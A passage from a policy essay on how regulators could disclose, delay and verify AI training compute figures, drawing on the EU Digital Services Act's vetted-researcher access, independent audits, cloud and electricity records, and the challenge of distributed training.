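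The threat from hostile states justifies hiding some facts about compute more than others. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that basic information about the location or capacity of computing hardware can reveal other strategic secrets. A government that knew how many chips a rival country's developers had could estimate what they might train next, and a list of sites could help it plan sabotage. Kolt and colleagues accordingly reserve data-centre locations, hardware lists and cloud suppliers for governments. The total compute used to train a finished model reveals none of these details. It could help a state judge how many chips it needs to train a similar model, but outside estimates already give it a rough idea. A regulator could therefore publish the total and withhold the hardware details.

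Kolt and colleagues point out that a duty to disclose safety tests may discourage companies from testing rigorously. Compute is different because companies can't train a model without it, though they can still choose a flattering way to count it. Evidence from other regimes is mixed on whether confidentiality encourages companies to report. Some large American companies stopped answering census surveys when confidentiality seemed to be at risk, but most European data centres failed to report even when promised it. Companies' honesty seems to depend at least as much on whether anyone checks and enforces the rules as on confidentiality. Publishing the figures lets outsiders compare them with their own estimates.

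As with the EU filings, the candour premise applies mainly to information that companies volunteer. Together, the three premises justify keeping plans and hardware locations secret, and perhaps new figures for a while, but not keeping the compute used to train an old model secret permanently.

### How long a delay is enough

If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it grows 5 × 5 = 25-fold in two years. A two-year-old frontier figure is then one twenty-fifth of today's. If the largest run today took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest two years ago took 2 × 10^25. The protection depends heavily on the growth rate, as the size of an old frontier figure relative to today's shows:

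| Delay | Fivefold yearly growth | Fourfold | Twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1/2.2 | 1/2 | 1/1.4 |
| 1 year | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 years | 1/25 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 3 years | 1/125 | 1/64 | 1/8 |

An old compute figure can also be a poor guide to how much compute a similar model needs now, because training methods improve. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses an estimate that pre-training becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could reproduce a two-year-old model with a ninth of the original compute.

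A rival could still project the old figure forward. If it knew that a company used exactly 2 × 10^25 FLOP two years ago and believed that the company's compute had grown between threefold and sevenfold a year, it would place today's figure between 1.8 × 10^26 and 9.8 × 10^26. That range is somewhat narrower than the one around an Epoch AI "confident" estimate, so the delay doesn't remove all the commercial value. But the projection would miss any sudden change in the company's plans, which is what a rival would most want to know.

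The delay should be a fixed period, which officials could lengthen if growth slowed. If a regulator instead released a figure once the largest run was 25 times as big, the release would reveal that someone had trained a model of that size. The period should start when training ends. If it started when the model became publicly available, a company could keep the figure secret indefinitely by using the model only internally.

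A two-year wait is normal for much research. Goldschlag notes that the Census Bureau's 2023 survey asked businesses about their use of AI from 2020 to 2022, and the answers came out in late 2024. But the delay would be a serious problem for legislators. In the example, the largest run today is five times a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the newest published figures would include no model above it. Legislators would also need a current count of models above the threshold, which the regulator could publish without the individual figures.

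### Vetted researchers under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets regulators grant researchers access to the internal data of platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since 2023, researchers have been able to request these companies' publicly accessible data, such as posts and "likes". The procedure for internal data began on 29 October 2025, when national regulators started to assess applications through a common portal, according to Medienrat (2025), the media regulator of Belgium's German-speaking community.

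Even for public data, the European Commission (2025) requires researchers to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what they need to study systemic risks. For internal data, they must also belong to a research organisation and commit to publishing their results free of charge. An application goes through these steps:

1. The researcher consults the platform's catalogue of internal data, which the platform must publish.
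2. The researcher applies through the portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that oversees the Act.
3. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established decides whether the researcher and the project qualify. If so, it sends the platform a reasoned request for the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It can do so only if it has no access to the data or if providing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must also suggest an alternative.
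5. The coordinator decides on the alternative, and the researcher gets access under agreed security conditions.

Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes Digital Services Coordinators as intermediaries between researchers and companies. A trade secret can change how a researcher gets the data, but it doesn't automatically let the company refuse access.

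The start has been slow. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reported 49 applications by 19 May 2026, all still under assessment. The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that a Commission official had confirmed that no researcher had obtained access. Most of the large platforms are established in Ireland. According to the law firm Matheson, the regulator there had not yet used its power to request data and had reportedly rejected one application. The Commission does not appear to have published a later count.

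Researchers have also had trouble getting reliable access to platforms' public data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes unexplained rejections, delays of weeks or months, and data that differ from what ordinary users see.

 

In those cases the companies decide who qualifies, whereas a regulator decides on access to internal data. The Commission has also fined X for failing to comply, its first such decision. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) points out that researchers must specify exactly which data they need without having seen them, a problem the regulator can't solve alone. The catalogues should help if companies describe their data honestly.

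That problem would be much smaller for compute. The relevant items would fit on one page, and the EU's documentation form for AI models already lists most of them. The rule on commercial interests could be harder to apply, because many of the people best qualified to study compute have worked for AI companies or received money from them.

Committees can vet requests for data on a larger scale. France's committee on statistical secrecy considers nearly 750 applications a year and gives access to 579 administrative sources, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*. A slow first year under Article 40 is therefore weak evidence against vetted access in general.

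On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Act, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) notes that the Act has no category for very large AI services. A request for training compute data would probably fail, because the data must help explain systemic risks in the EU, and a study of growth in compute is only loosely connected to the risks of one search service. A compute law modelled on Article 40 would have to name such studies as a permitted purpose.

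### Auditors who publish only conclusions

An auditor can see more than any other outsider because it publishes so little. How much it needs to see depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small programs, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's inner workings the probe could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. (Its size stands for the auditor's own compute, which has nothing to do with the compute used to train the model.)

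The probes had three tasks. For estimating whether 1,650 small models treated two groups differently, more queries and larger probes helped more than deeper access. For detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answers for others, access to the model's inner workings was decisive. For detecting lies by four large language models, the first level of access to the inner workings helped a lot and further access added little.

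An auditor can therefore sometimes make up for limited access with more data or compute. These were laboratory tests, mostly on very small models, and none involved checking a training compute figure. But the same method could show which records an auditor of compute needs. For example, if a company refused to show its training code, the auditor might be able to use invoices and electricity readings instead. The result on swapped answers suggests that it is risky to rely on whatever the company chooses to hand over.

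Goyal and colleagues also describe a choice between a few evaluators embedded in companies, with deep access, and a larger number of more independent auditors who see less. The independent auditors may be enough for compute, because much of the evidence is outside the company.

The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish an independent audit each year. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) report that Pornhub's auditor rejected the company's reasons for not verifying ages across its site and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. They also find the documents long, legalistic and hard to understand. A compute audit could be much shorter, stating which counting rules the company followed and whether its reported total was accurate to within, say, 30%.

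### Checking a reported figure

The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers self-reporting no substitute for outside verification. For compute, regulators or auditors could often use records held by other companies. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that cloud companies already have the billing and technical data to estimate how much compute a customer used, and probably to distinguish training from running finished models, without seeing the customer's code or data.

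For the invented run from the first section, with 30,000 chips running for 35 days, the records might look like this:

| Record | Who holds it | Entry | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute report | Developer | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Chips ran at 40% of their rated speed |
| Invoice | Cloud company | 25.2 million chip-hours | At most 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip sales | Chip-maker | 30,000 chips | At most 25.2 million chip-hours in 35 days |
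| Electricity meter | Building operator | 35,400 megawatt-hours | About 25 million chip-hours, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling |

The invoice, like the chip-days in the EU's documentation form, would reveal a large understatement but not a smaller one. Suppose a run took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation and the company reported 9.5 × 10^25, just below a threshold of 10^26. The reported figure would imply 32% utilisation, which is within the usual range. Catching the understatement would require the training logs, which show how quickly the model processed its data.

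The invoices would also help an auditor check an itemised report, because the entries for pre-training, synthetic data and abandoned runs should add up to no more than the compute the developer paid for. A cloud company can't tell from its bills whether a run was a failed experiment or trained a teacher model, so the auditor would still need the developer's records to check each entry.

These checks are weaker when a developer owns its data centres. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover such companies too, but then the same company would supply both the report and the usage records. Chip sales and the grid operator's electricity readings would be the main independent evidence.

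More ambitious schemes would build the check into the hardware. Belfield mentions sending randomly chosen chips a cryptographic puzzle that they can solve in time only if they are idle. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters that detect tampering, though these can't show what the chips are calculating. Some experts think hardware that could verify claims between rival states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. A national reporting law doesn't need to wait for such hardware, because it can compel companies to provide invoices and sales records.

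### Training spread over many sites

Checks on data centres rely on the assumption that a large training run needs a large, visible cluster. Rahman modelled a developer that divided its chips among many small sites, which trained mostly on their own and occasionally exchanged updates over the internet. He concluded that a determined developer could exceed existing compute thresholds this way without any single site being large enough to register.

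The finding depends on extrapolation, since the largest published run of this kind took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. Rahman acknowledges that his figures become very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development, and his model is about evading such limits. He finds that the extra cost makes the approach unattractive today. A company that only had to report its compute would have little reason to pay that much to hide it.

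The study still matters for how governments define a cluster. The abandoned American rule would have required a developer to report a run above 10^26 operations wherever it took place. But small sites with slow connections would not have counted as a reportable cluster, so officials would have lost a way to check whether a developer using them had reported the run. Honest developers may also spread training over several large data centres because one site can't get enough electricity, so a filing for each building would not show the whole run.

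Rahman recommends registering clusters by their memory as well as their computing speed, and tracking chips wherever they are. Distributed training is less efficient and needs more chips, so a registry that follows most chips would be hard to evade. He also recommends inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, but expects limits on internet speed or monitoring of internet traffic to help little. For research data, the duty to report should therefore apply to the developer and the model, with records of clusters and chips used to check what developers report.

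### Cost, capture and the limits of compute

Reporting would cost developers very little compared with training. A company that spent 1,000 hours a year on it at $200 an hour would pay $200,000, or about 0.14% of the $140 million cost of a run of 10^26 operations at the invented prices used earlier. The public cost depends more on how the access system is designed. A new secure centre for 15 companies' data would be wasteful, but an agency could add the data to an existing centre. Vetting each application takes officials' time, and charging researchers fees can favour rich institutions. Alliancy reports a similar concern about the EU's coming system for health data, where data holders may charge for preparing the records. Compute data need so little preparation that an agency could reasonably waive the fee.

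Regulatory capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a more serious objection. Officials need technical expertise concentrated in AI companies, and staff move between the agencies and the companies. Secrecy makes capture harder to notice, because outsiders can't see whether an agency accepts doubtful figures. Researchers with access could notice, if they can publish criticism without losing that access. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) calls for safeguards to protect vetted researchers from undue influence. Auditors have a similar conflict of interest if the companies they audit pay them, though the Pornhub case shows that an auditor can still reach a conclusion the company doesn't want.

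Compute figures alone would miss gains from better algorithms, so the objection that compute is a poor measure of ability is partly right. PIIE estimates that American AI production, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, and that better algorithms contributed more than either additional data centres or more efficient chips. But researchers can't measure algorithmic progress without knowing how much compute each model took, so the importance of algorithms is also a reason to collect the figures.

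Belfield acknowledges that compute-based rules would make much less sense if larger runs stopped producing better models, or if algorithms or distributed training improved enough. Officials would notice such a change sooner if they had compute figures and test scores for the same models. They would also need figures for efficient models below the legal threshold, which they could get by setting a lower threshold for a short statistical report than for the safety duties.
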